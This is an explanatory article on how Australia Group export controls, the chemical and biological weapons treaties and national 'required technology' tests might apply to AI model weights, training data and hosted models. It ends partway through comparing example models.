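# Australia Group controls on technology and software, and how they apply to AI models

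## The Australia Group, its control lists and the parts of an AI model

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement through which 42 countries and the European Union agree on common export controls against chemical and biological weapons. An export control requires a seller to obtain a government licence before sending certain items abroad. The Group wrote its lists mainly for physical goods such as chemicals, pathogens, reactors and fermenters. Many of these are dual-use, meaning they have legitimate civilian uses but could also be used for weapons. The lists also cover technology and some software related to those goods, including technology sent by email or explained over the telephone.

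Artificial intelligence (AI) models can now answer detailed questions about biology and design new proteins, so exporters and governments have to work out whether existing controls apply to them. No entry on the lists names an AI model. Whether a model needs a licence therefore depends on how general terms, which governments chose with blueprints and manuals in mind, apply to files of numbers and to services that run over a network.

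### Origin and membership

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. According to the Australia Group's *History*, the team also found that Iraq had bought at least some of the precursor chemicals (the ingredients of chemical agents) through legitimate trade. In response, several governments required licences to export certain chemicals, but their rules differed, and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985.

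The Australia Group's controls expanded as new cases came to light. In the Rabta affair of the late 1980s, a network of western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons facility, which led governments to tighten their chemical controls considerably (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Participants extended the controls to biological weapons in 1991. They later added manufacturing equipment, its related technology and software, and provisions aimed at terrorists as well as states.

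The participants include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and every EU member state. India was the most recent to join, in 2018. China and Russia are not participants. All participants are parties to the two treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. A country can adopt the Group's lists and guidelines without becoming a participant, as Kazakhstan did in 2015 and, according to the Australia Group (2026), Albania and Montenegro did in 2025.

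Participants decide everything by consensus, so a single objection can block a new entry. They hold a plenary each year, usually in Paris, and normally meet once more between plenaries. Licensing officials settle most changes to the lists in a subgroup called the Implementation Meeting, while a separate group of technical experts follows new technologies. The 2026 plenary discussed AI as one of these technologies. Brockmann judges that the Australia Group has reached consensus on list changes more consistently than the three comparable regimes, which cover missiles, nuclear goods, and conventional arms, but also reports that outside observers often complain that bodies of this kind are slow to control emerging technology.

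None of these decisions binds an exporter directly. The Australia Group describes itself as an informal arrangement "with no legally binding obligations for participants". A company in Boston that ships a listed item without a licence breaks US law only because the United States has copied the entry into its own regulations.

### What an entry looks like

The Australia Group publishes five common control lists. Three cover chemical weapons precursors, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens, respectively. The other two cover dual-use equipment, one for chemical manufacturing and one for biological work, and both include related technology and software.

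Equipment entries use measurable thresholds. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters, the vessels in which laboratories and drug companies grow micro-organisms or living cells. A fermenter is on the list if it can grow them to produce viruses or toxins without releasing aerosols and has a total internal volume of 20 litres or more. In 2002, participants agreed to lower the volume threshold from 100 litres. Smaller fermenters are not on the list, but they appear in an annex of items about which governments should alert industry, with special attention to bulk orders and to designs that let a buyer combine several units.

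The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) controls a reaction vessel only if it holds more than 100 and less than 20,000 litres and every surface that touches the chemicals is made of a listed material. These materials include glass, titanium, tantalum, fluoropolymers and alloys with a high nickel content. The list exempts equipment specially designed for a civil purpose, such as food processing, if the design makes it unsuitable for handling chemical warfare agents or their listed precursors.

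In both cases, an exporter can tell from a data sheet whether the item is on the list, without knowing who the buyer is.

### From the Group's list to a licence decision

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a 50-litre fermenter abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, lists fermenters under entry 2B352 of its national control list, with the same 20-litre threshold as the Group's list. The Bureau's *Part 742*, the chapter of the regulations that sets out the reasons for control, requires a licence for equipment in this entry to every destination except members of the Australia Group. The manufacturer would therefore need a licence to sell the fermenter to Brazil, which is not a member, but not to Japan, which is. The Bureau justifies the exemption by saying that each member has an effective export control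 system of its own.

Officials then review the Brazilian application case by case. They must refuse it if the fermenter would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons at any stage, from the first design work to actual use. Among other things, they consider whether the stated use is plausible for this buyer, how likely the fermenter is to be diverted, the importing country's non-proliferation record, and whether any party to the deal has engaged in illegal procurement before. The Bureau reviews applications for Russia and Belarus under a policy of denial, with narrow exceptions.

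The American criteria closely resemble those in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). Under the Guidelines, a government refuses a transfer if it judges that the item is meant for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. The decision is left to that government's "sole and sovereign judgment", so two participants can disagree about the same buyer. The Group's "no undercut" policy limits the effect of such disagreements. If the United States refuses to license the fermenter and the same customer then orders a similar one from a German firm, Germany has undertaken to consult the United States before granting a licence.

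Licence refusals are uncommon. The Australia Group's *Background Paper* stresses that licensing requirements are "not automatic bans", and European figures support this. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), EU states issued 18,549 individual licences in 2024 and reported 487 denials. Those numbers cover all dual-use goods, including nuclear and encryption items, so they give only a rough idea of outcomes in chemical and biological cases. Much of the value of licensing is that it lets a government see the sale. The Australia Group concedes that nobody can measure the effect of its controls in absolute terms, and credits them mainly with making weapons programmes more expensive and companies more alert.

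Australia Group decisions take time to become national law, and the delay varies. For automated peptide synthesizers, machines that build chains of amino acids, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) records a first call for public comment in September 2022, a proposed US rule in April 2023, agreement in the Group at the 2024 plenary, and a binding US entry on 23 December 2024. The European Union usually updates its list once a year. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the latest revision brought in decisions that the Group and two other regimes had taken during 2025. The revision entered into force only on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide for exporters by the trade-software company AEB. An item can therefore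 need a licence in one participating country months before it needs one in another. AI developers often release several generations of a model in that time.

### How technology and software attach to the goods

Both equipment lists control "technology" that is "directly associated with" the listed items, because a buyer who couldn't import a fermenter could otherwise get the drawings and build one. The listed items are equipment, pathogens and toxins on the biological side, and equipment, precursors and warfare agents on the chemical side.

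The Australia Group defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. It can be technical data, meaning recorded information such as blueprints, formulae, tables, models and manuals. It can also be technical assistance, such as instruction, training or consulting, which can be spoken. If the American manufacturer emails production drawings for the 50-litre fermenter to an engineer in São Paulo, it exports technology. If one of its staff talks the engineer through the construction by telephone, that is technical assistance. The Group's definition of "export" includes transmitting technology by electronic media, fax or telephone. The US list has matching entries for technology to develop, produce or use the equipment, so the email to Brazil can need a licence just as the fermenter does.

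The controls have limits. A licence for a fermenter also covers the minimum technology that the same customer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it. The controls exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information necessary for a patent application. They also apply only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so participants can apply them differently.

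The Group defines software as one or more programs, or microprograms (sequences of elementary machine instructions), fixed in a tangible medium. It defines a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into executable form. The Group controls technology associated with every listed item, but it controls software only where an entry mentions it. The two equipment lists mention software twice: software for certain machines that synthesize DNA and other nucleic acids, and dedicated software for toxic gas monitors. The fermenter entry does not mention software, so a program for running a fermenter is not controlled software under the Group's text, although a manual for running the same fermenter may well be controlled technology.

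Whether an AI model counts as "technology" or "software" matters a good deal, and the answer may differ for different parts of the model.

### The parts of an AI model

People speak of exporting "a model" as if it were one object. In practice several different things can cross a border, together or separately.

The central part of an AI model is its weights, the numerical parameters that it learns in training and that determine its outputs. Training usually starts from arbitrary numbers. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a very long list of numbers stored in one or more files. No engineer wrote those numbers, and a biologist would learn nothing from reading them, but anyone with suitable hardware can copy the files and run the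 model. A model is called open-weight when its developer lets anyone download the weights.

Weights cannot be used without inference code, the program that loads them, converts a user's request into numbers, runs the calculation and converts the result back into words or a molecular structure. Inference code is software in the everyday sense. It is often short compared with the weights, and it is easy to find for common model designs, so a recipient may already have it and need only the weights file.

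Training data is the material a model learns from, such as text, genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. A developer may send it to a foreign partner or data centre before any model exists. Some data sets might contain information that is sensitive whether or not anyone trains a model on them.

The last two parts belong together. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send queries over a network. They receive the output, which may be a paragraph of advice, computer code or a protein sequence. A customer in São Paulo can therefore use a model in California without holding a copy.

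Whether a developer hands over a model's weights or only sells access makes a large difference to the risk of misuse. Whoever hosts a model can refuse requests, log them or close accounts. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, points out that once a developer publishes the weights, other people can remove the model's safeguards and circulate the altered version. Sandbrink also grants that openness generally makes further research easiest.

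Models also differ in their training data. A general language model trains on large amounts of text, including scientific papers and discussion forums, and answers in ordinary language. Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, introduced the term "biological design tool" for a system that trains on biological data and helps design proteins or other biological agents. His examples include RFDiffusion, from academic research, and ProGen2, from industry. Such a tool typically returns a sequence or a structure, and the user needs training to use it.

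Sandbrink expected the two kinds of model to create different risks. Language models could spread existing knowledge to more people, for instance by explaining a technique to a novice or helping to find out why an experiment failed. Design tools could extend what experts can make. He described much of this as speculative, and his account of what the tools could do is now dated, but the distinction still helps in reading the control lists. A language model's advice looks much like the instruction and consulting that the Group calls technical assistance, while a newly designed protein sequence has no such obvious counterpart.

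The line between language models and design tools was never sharp. Sandbrink thought that language models further trained on biological data might become the most powerful design tools, and that language models could let non-specialists operate the specialised tools in plain language. He also saw a problem for the Group's pathogen lists, which identify agents by taxonomy, or the kind of organism or toxin they are. He argued that design tools would probably make it easier to create harmful agents that resemble nothing on such a list.

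## How treaty duties not to assist weapons programmes become export licences

The two treaties behind the Group's lists define weapons by purpose, not by naming agents. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no justification for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. In 2011 the BWC Review Conference, a periodic meeting of the treaty's parties, confirmed that the ban includes artificially created agents, whatever their origin. An organism designed with AI and made as a weapon is therefore illegal even if no list mentions it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, also defines chemical weapons broadly.

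However, it is hard to check at a border what goods are for, because a fermenter bound for a vaccine plant looks the same as one bound for a weapons laboratory. A series of declarations, resolutions and guidelines, only some of them legally binding, connects the treaty bans to the licence that an exporter has to apply for.

### The promises not to transfer and not to assist

In Article III of the BWC, states promise not to transfer banned agents, toxins, weapons, equipment or means of delivery to "any recipient whatsoever". They also promise not to help, encourage or persuade other states, groups of states or international organisations "in any way" to make or acquire these items. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* reproduces the article.

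For dual-use goods, the promise not to assist weapons programmes matters more than the ban on transfers. The BWC covers only equipment designed to use an agent for hostile purposes, which excludes an ordinary fermenter. A government can therefore let a fermenter go to a vaccine maker without transferring anything the treaty bans, but if it lets the same fermenter go to a weapons programme, it may be helping to produce a banned agent.

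By the same reasoning, handing over a file of AI model weights could be assistance. The duty not to assist "in any way" covers help in any form, so drawings, spoken advice and a model that gives advice could all qualify. Handing over the weights is not a banned transfer, because they are not an agent, a toxin or a device for spreading one.

Article I(1)(d) of the CWC similarly forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do something the treaty prohibits. "Anyone" includes companies and terrorist groups, whereas the BWC's ban on assistance mentions only states and international organisations. The BWC's parties have tried to narrow this difference by declaration. In 2011 they reaffirmed that Article III covers any recipient at the international, national or sub-national level.

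Both articles bind governments, and fermenter manufacturers and AI developers are not parties to either treaty. Neither article specifies what a government must do about private sales, or how much the helper has to know about the recipient's plans.

### How review conferences brought in export controls

The BWC has no inspectors and no organisation to carry it out. Its parties instead meet at review conferences, usually every five years, where they can agree on how to interpret an article. The 2011 review conference called on all parties to adopt "effective national export controls" under Article III, so that they authorise transfers only for purposes the treaty allows. A government can't authorise a transfer it doesn't know about, so this amounts to a call for some kind of licensing. In the next paragraph of its declaration, the conference warned parties not to use Article III to restrict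 transfers for peaceful purposes.

The declaration does not identify which exports need permission. Annamaria Viterbo observes, in a chapter of de Guttry, Frulli and colleagues' *International Law and Chemical, Biological, Radio-Nuclear (CBRN) Events* (2022), that review conferences have never adopted a list of biological agents. The treaty's wording lets it cover new science but leaves exporters and researchers without a clear rule. The Australia Group's lists provide one for the states that use them.

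The CWC lists toxic chemicals and their precursors in three Schedules, grouped by the danger they pose and their legitimate uses. Each Schedule has its own rules on transfers. Parties may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous, only to one another and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals, which have wide commercial uses, to non-parties if the recipient state certifies the end use. The Schedules contain only chemicals, so the treaty restricts transfers of reactors, blueprints and software only through its general ban on assistance.

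At the BWC's 2022 review conference, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, discussion of Article III concentrated on export controls and how to balance them against the treaty's promise of peaceful exchange. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that the parties could not agree on a final declaration. They set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and urged it to finish, preferably before the end of 2025. In June 2026, the Australia Group was still encouraging the working group to make progress. The next review conference is due by 2027.

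### Resolution 1540 and the legal weight of the lists

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) was, according to Brockmann, the first international legal requirement for states to maintain adequate export control systems. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every UN member, including states that have joined neither treaty. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made governments more willing to accept such controls, and the resolution focuses on "non-State actors" such as terrorist groups.

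Paragraph 3 requires every state to establish "appropriate controls over related materials". These must include laws on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, checks on end users, and criminal or civil penalties. States must also control the financing and transport of exports that would contribute to proliferation.

Much therefore depends on what "related materials" means. The Council defined them as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery, and that are "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists". The definition does not mention software, and the Council did not define technology. A government that wanted to rely on the resolution to control an AI model would have to argue that the model is technology or add it to its national control list as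 technology.

The Australia Group is a multilateral arrangement, and its lists cover technology. One could therefore argue that the resolution has turned an informal group's lists into global law, because anything the Group lists becomes a related material that every UN member must control. The preamble offers some support for this reading, since the Council welcomed the efforts of multilateral arrangements that contribute to non-proliferation.

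The rest of the text makes that reading hard to sustain. The Council did not name the Australia Group, and it required only "appropriate" controls. It recognised that control lists are useful and called on states to develop them "when necessary", which is weaker wording than the "decides" that introduces the binding paragraphs. It also ruled out any interpretation that would alter the rights of parties to the BWC or the CWC. The World Trade Organization notes that neither the resolution nor the committee that monitors it endorses or requires any particular list. A state would not breach the resolution merely by controlling fermenters only from 30 litres upwards, but having no controls on biological equipment at all would be much harder to defend.

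Lawyers also disagree about whether the lists can help to interpret the treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice carries substantial weight if it shows that the parties agree on what a treaty means. Viterbo argues that the Group's lists fail this test because all the parties to the treaty must accept the same understanding of it, and cites the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on Antarctic whaling as confirmation. Viterbo considers the lists at most a "supplementary means" of interpretation, a weaker aid for resolving ambiguity, and thinks even that status is certain only among the Group's members. Joyner and Marauhn would give the lists the stronger status of later practice.

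Viterbo's position seems safer. On that view, if the Group listed an AI model, the entry would be evidence of how 42 governments understand their duty not to assist weapons programmes, but it would not prove that China, a party to both treaties, breaks them by letting its developers export a similar model.

The Group's lists have spread mainly because states copy them. Brockmann reports that most of the states that have introduced export control systems since 2004 use some version of these lists. Some consult them when drafting their own, while others adopt the European Union's dual-use list, which combines the Group's lists with those of the other regimes. A change the Group agrees on can therefore become law in a country that had no part in the decision.

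### What the Guidelines tell a licensing officer

The Australia Group's Guidelines connect the treaty duties to individual licence applications. Their stated purpose is to limit the risks of proliferation and terrorism by controlling "tangible and intangible transfers" that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons activities. An intangible transfer passes on technology or software without a physical shipment, for example by email, download or conversation. The Guidelines would therefore apply to a download of model weights if the weights fell under an entry on the Group's control lists.

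The Guidelines cite Article III of the BWC, Article I of the CWC and the relevant Security Council resolutions as their basis. They also state that participants do not intend to impede trade or cooperation that "could not contribute" to weapons activities. This assurance covers little, since almost any dual-use item could contribute to a weapon.

A participating government applies the Guidelines to every transfer of a listed item, although it may use faster procedures for destinations with consistently excellent non-proliferation credentials. Officials apply the refusal test (a weapons or terrorist purpose, or a significant risk of diversion) using "all available, persuasive information", and they don't need proof of a crime or treaty violation. They can refuse an honest buyer if they think someone else is likely to obtain the item.

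The Guidelines list factors for officials to weigh, and governments may add others. Some match the American criteria, such as any history of illicit procurement and whether the stated use makes sense for the item. Officials also consider whether a government has refused this end user before, whether the end user has diverted an earlier shipment or can store the item securely, and how credible any distributor or broker is. They look at the recipient state's chemical and biological activities, its treaty commitments, and the strength of export controls there and in any country along the route. They also assess the risk that terrorists will acquire the item.

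Before approving a sale, the exporting government should satisfy itself that the buyer does not intend to re-export the goods, or that the buyer's government would control a re-export under the same Guidelines. If it cannot, it should obtain assurances that nobody will pass the goods to a third country without its consent.

Suppose a national law did control the weights of a biological design tool, and a British company wanted to send them to a hospital in Brazil. Officials could examine the hospital's record and the stated use much as they would for a fermenter. Secure storage would be harder to check, because a thief can copy a file without removing the original. Assurances about re-export would also be harder to check. An inspector can visit the hospital and count its fermenters, but can't confirm that there is no second copy of the weights. Applying the factors also requires an end user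 to assess, and a developer that posts its weights online has no particular one in mind.

The "no undercut" policy also has a gap for technology and software. The duty to consult applies only to an export that is "essentially identical" to the refused one. The Guidelines define that phrase as the same biological agent or chemical, or dual-use equipment with the same or similar specifications going to the same consignee. This definition omits technology and software, although the Guidelines as a whole cover them. If the United States refused to license a set of fermenter drawings or a model's weights, Germany would not clearly have to consult it before approving a similar export.

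### Where the lists fall short of the treaty duty and where they exceed it

The lists are much narrower than a promise not to assist "in any way". A company that knowingly sells a 10-litre fermenter to a weapons programme helps that programme, even though the fermenter is below the 20-litre threshold. A government that permitted the sale could hardly defend itself under Article III by pointing to the threshold. The Guidelines partly address such cases with a separate clause on unlisted items, whose application depends on what the exporter knows or what the authorities tell it.

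Licensing under the Guidelines is also limited to transfers to destinations beyond a government's jurisdiction or control, while the treaty promises are not. Article III has none of the exemptions in the Group's lists, such as the one for information in the public domain.

The treaty duty and export licensing can cover very different things, as a hosted AI model shows. If a scientist in a foreign weapons programme uses a model hosted in California to work out why a production run failed, the scientist has received assistance in the ordinary sense, even though the weights stay in California and the answer may not concern any item on the lists. It is less clear whether the United States would have broken its promise, because a private company gave the help and Article III does not settle how far a government is responsible for what companies do. The 2011 call for export controls suggests that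 the parties at least expect governments to regulate private exporters.

In other respects the lists go further than the treaties. The manufacturer of a 50-litre fermenter needs a licence to sell it to a Brazilian vaccine maker even if nobody suspects the buyer of anything. The BWC does not require permission for that sale. Governments base the requirement on the fermenter's volume because they can't measure the buyer's intentions, so they review many innocent sales to find a few dangerous ones. Viterbo notes that the Group also lists almost 50 chemical precursors that do not appear in the CWC's Schedules.

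### The dispute over peaceful uses

The Group's critics object most to the licensing of innocent trade, and the treaties give them a legal argument. Article X of the BWC requires parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information for peaceful purposes, and to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development. CBW Events, a project that follows the treaty meetings, describes the article as part of a bargain in which states gave up biological weapons and accepted controls on hostile uses, on the understanding that peaceful access would continue. Article XI of the CWC is more specific. It bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the treaty and that would impede peaceful trade in chemicals or the spread of chemical knowledge.

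Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, argue that the Group's controls violate these articles. They regard the Group as a cartel of industrialised suppliers that restricts trade with countries that have accepted the same bans. Brockmann recounts that non-aligned states raised this complaint while governments were negotiating the CWC, and again in talks on a verification system for the BWC after the Group began to control biological items in 1991. The dispute eased in the early 2000s but never ended. At the 2022 BWC review conference, the United States accepted the idea of a body for international cooperation, which it had previously opposed. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* reports that Iran, Cuba and other non-aligned states nevertheless repeated their complaint that "unilateral coercive measures" deny them vaccines,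 materials and equipment.

China has taken the argument to the UN General Assembly. In November 2021 it proposed a resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses, which asserts that all countries have a right to exchange equipment, materials, science and technology for peaceful purposes (Zhang, 2021, *Arms-curbs proposal by China passed in UN*). The committee vote was close. Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that 55 countries, including the United States, voted against it, and that China's representative complained of the "abuse" of export controls. The Assembly adopted that resolution and two more with the same title, in 2022 and 2024. These resolutions do not bind states, but many governments saw them as an attack on the Australia Group and the other export control regimes.

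According to Brockmann, none of the Group's 42 participating states voted for any of the three resolutions. Argentina abstained twice and then voted against, and India abstained each time. Kazakhstan, which had adopted the Group's lists and guidelines in 2015, voted for all three. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) names it among the 27 sponsors of the first. A government can evidently apply the Group's controls and still resent how a self-selected group of suppliers writes them. Brockmann thinks the resolutions attracted support partly because they drew on many older grievances, including over sanctions and individual licensing decisions.

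The participants reply that licensing is how they keep their promises under Article III of the BWC and Article I of the CWC. They add that it helps trade. The Australia Group said in its 2026 plenary statement that effective export controls provide the "confidence, trust and assurance" that make trade in sensitive items possible. On this reasoning, a supplier will more readily sell a fermenter to a country it trusts not to pass the equipment on. Participants also offer to help other states write export control laws, which they present as cooperation under Article X of the BWC.

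The low rate of refusals in Europe gives the reply some support, but it doesn't measure delays, legal costs or orders never placed. Brockmann points to a growing body of research linking comprehensive export controls to economic benefits for the states that adopt them, though he describes the benefits only as apparent. Viterbo finds the participants' case stronger for biology than for chemistry. The BWC has no verification system, so no other body does the job that licensing does, whereas the CWC has an organisation with sole responsibility for verifying compliance. The existence of that organisation is a weaker objection to controls on technology and software, which the CWC's Schedules do not list.

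Unclear controls can also do harm even when no export licence is refused. Viterbo noted in 2022 that the Group had not clarified whether its controls applied to samples or genetic sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, at a time when researchers needed them to develop vaccines and tests.

Controls on AI models would reopen this argument, and the participants would find their position difficult to defend. Article X expressly protects the exchange of scientific and technological information, and a tool that designs proteins for a weapons programme can also design them for a vaccine laboratory. Brockmann observes that governments increasingly use export controls to compete economically, and counts AI among the technologies that states have begun to control outside the regimes, alone or in small groups. Countries that already suspect the Group of protecting its members' industries would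 have reason to ask whether a new entry on the control lists was meant to prevent weapons programmes or to limit competition.

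## When model weights count as controlled technology

Under the Australia Group's text, a file of model weights is controlled technology if it is specific information that is necessary to develop, produce or use a product and is directly associated with an item on the lists. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States apply a narrower test. A model trained on data about a single listed toxin can pass both tests, but the large general models that most people use probably pass neither. Governments would not need a new entry for AI models that the existing controls already cover.

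### The wording of the Group's control

The Group does not define "directly associated with", but "directly" most likely excludes information that is equally useful to people who don't use listed items. Production drawings for a 50-litre fermenter qualify because they describe only a listed item. A fermentation textbook probably does not, because it would be just as useful to a brewer. A consultant's report on growing cells in large volumes is harder to classify, because the customer could apply it to a 10-litre vessel, which is not listed, or to a 200-litre one, which is.

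"Specific information" is harder to apply to weights. A biologist can't read them, but that is a weak reason to say they aren't information, because the Australia Group counts instructions stored on disks, tapes and read-only memories as technical data, and people need a machine to read those too. A stronger reason for doubt is that a model composes a new answer to each request and sometimes invents details, whereas a stored manual yields the same text every time. An official who wanted to treat weights as information about a toxin would have to run the model and see what it reliably produces.

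The Group also leaves the word "specific" undefined. A general language model may have learned precise facts about a listed toxin along with unrelated subjects such as French grammar and tax law. Its weights file as a whole is not specific to any subject, but officials who judge only the sensitive part can't say where in the file it is. A model's knowledge of one subject usually depends on many weights that are also used for other subjects.

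"Necessary" makes more sense if it refers to a kind of information that someone must have to do the work, rather than to a particular document. If it referred to particular documents, almost nothing would be controlled, because an engineer who can't get one company's fermenter drawings can use a competitor's. The broader reading still excludes information that is merely convenient, such as model output that saves a trained microbiologist a week in the library. A model is much closer to necessary if it supplies a production detail that a company has kept secret and without which the process fails.

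The information must also be for the "development", "production" or "use" of a product. Development covers every stage before production, and the Group's examples include design, design research, design concepts and design data. Biological design tools do this kind of work. Information can therefore be technology for a product that does not exist yet. "Use" means only operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing something, terms that suit a fermenter but hardly a bacterium. Information about treating people after exposure to a toxin does not fit any of the three terms.

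The Group's examples of technical data include blueprints, plans, diagrams, formulae, tables and "models". The use of this word predates the AI models now in dispute. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces it in the US definition of technology to at least 1996. Next to blueprints and diagrams, it most naturally means a scale model of a plant or a set of equations that describes a process. Brockmann, who studies export controls at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), nevertheless concluded in 2026 that technical data could "conceivably" include algorithms, training data and fully trained models.

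The text can be read to cover model weights, though the word "models" adds little support for that reading. The Group introduces its examples with "such as", so the list is open. An official who decided that weights are not "models" in the older sense could still treat them as a table of numbers or an unlisted form of data. Being a model is also not enough to make something technology, since a scale model of a brewery needs no licence. Most cases will depend on whether the weights are specific, necessary and directly associated with a listed item. Weights might also count as software, which the Group controls more narrowly.

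### The narrower test in national law

National lists mostly use "required" instead of "directly associated with", as the Group's text permits. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines required technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

The drawings for the 50-litre fermenter show how much this can exclude. They include the legs, the stirrer motor and the seals that keep aerosols inside, all of which are necessary for production. However, the fermenter is on the list because it holds at least 20 litres and does not release aerosols. The drawings of the seals are therefore required technology, but those of the legs are not, because the legs have nothing to do with either property.

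The manufacturer still needs a licence if the buyer wants the seals for a brewery tank. The UK definition recognises that different goods may share required technology. The list's General Technology Note, which governs all the dual-use categories except nuclear goods, keeps such technology controlled even when it could also be used for unlisted goods. An AI developer therefore can't avoid the test just by showing that a model also has civilian uses.

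The UK government uses the Group's phrase, "directly associated with", for nuclear goods. Lawyers normally assume that two different phrases in one document have different meanings, which supports treating "required" as a separate and stricter test. The UK text is broader than the Group's in one respect, since its examples of technical data include algorithms.

The "required" test is easier to apply to a fermenter than to a toxin, because the fermenter entry sets a minimum volume while a toxin is listed by name. The toxin's controlled characteristic is probably being that toxin, with its particular effect. Required technology would then be whatever enables someone to make that toxin, as opposed to proteins in general. The test also assumes that an exporter can separate the required portion from the rest, as a manufacturer can by removing the seal drawings from a folder before emailing it.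 A developer can't remove the information about one toxin from a general model's weights in the same way, so either the whole file needs a licence or none of it does.

The UK took its dual-use list from EU law, and the EU applies the same test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of goods in the same nine categories. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no change to the general notes that year. The November 2026 revision added items ranging from chip-making equipment to a ceramic powder, and AEB mentions no AI models among them. New British lists were also due on 1 December 2026. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a copy of the official notice, describes updates on semiconductors, advanced computing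 and specialised materials, and the Australia Group's 2025 decisions, but no change to the meaning of "required".

According to Mayer Brown, the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, while the regulations under the Act use the word "required". The Commerce Department may therefore be able to widen its test without new legislation.

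Recent American actions reveal little about how officials would apply "necessary" or "required" to a biological model. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a separate control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes this as the first export control on weights and notes that the government later rescinded it. Creating a new control suggests that BIS did not think the existing technology entries covered such weights, although governments sometimes add an entry just to remove doubt. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export two of them. The department's letter relied on powers over emerging technology and military intelligence, and Mayer Brown notes that it identified no item for which the models were necessary or required.

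### Looking for signs of purpose

These definitions don't give exporters a method for examining a model. SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of the model's development, starting with the learning algorithm, the general procedure a program uses to adjust the weights. Developers share these algorithms widely and use them for many kinds of model, so in most cases an algorithm would not be "required" for a controlled item, even if the finished model were.

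Training data can reveal more about a developer's purpose. Raw data enables little by itself, but developers select it, label it and often trim or extend it before training, and these choices reflect what they want the model to do. A collection restricted to one family of toxins, with a potency label on every entry, reveals a good deal about that purpose, while a public database of protein sequences reveals almost nothing. At the last stage, an exporter would consider how far the characteristics the developer built into the trained model enable someone to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

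SIPRI was mainly considering military and security systems. Many arms producers label their own data or commission proprietary datasets, which makes the resulting model's purpose easier to establish. The method is less informative for large language models and many protein models, which learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data. SIPRI also accepts that some widely sold, general-purpose models will be used in sensitive systems, and that controlling every transfer of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

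Purpose is also separate from the "required" test, which measures what a technology contributes to a controlled characteristic. A vaccine laboratory could train a model with good intentions and still produce a file that is peculiarly responsible for producing a listed toxin, while a weapons programme could train a model that doesn't work. Signs of purpose are good evidence of what a model probably does and are much cheaper to collect than laboratory results, but the exporter would still have to test the model.

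### Four models under both tests

Suppose a British company wants to send a model's weights to a customer in Brazil. The company has never published the weights and did not train the model as basic research, so the exemptions for public information and basic science do not apply.

A general language model will ordinarily fail both tests. Its weights are recorded data, so their form does not exclude them, and some of what the model has learned about microbiology may bear on the production of listed agents. But the weights are not directly associated with those agents, because they bear equally on law, cooking and everything else. Where the model repeats what is in textbooks, they are hardly necessary either. They fall even further short of the "required" test, because an ability to explain fermentation is not peculiarly responsible for a fermenter's ability to contain aerosols.

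The answer could change if the company had trained the language model on confidential production records for a listed toxin and the model could reproduce them. The records would be the controlled technology, and the weights would be a way to carry them abroad. A test showing that the model answers biology questions better than most experts would probably not change the answer, because neither the Group's definition nor the national ones include a capability threshold. A model can therefore raise real concern about misuse and still fall outside the technology controls.

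A broad protein design model comes closer to being controlled technology. Biological design tools already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Designing proteins easily fits the word "development", but the product under development has to be a listed item, and the model can propose an enzyme for washing powder as readily as a toxin. It has no direct association with any listed toxin, much as a general drawing program has none with a fermenter. It also fails the "required" test, because its general ability to design proteins does not produce the particular characteristics of any one toxin.

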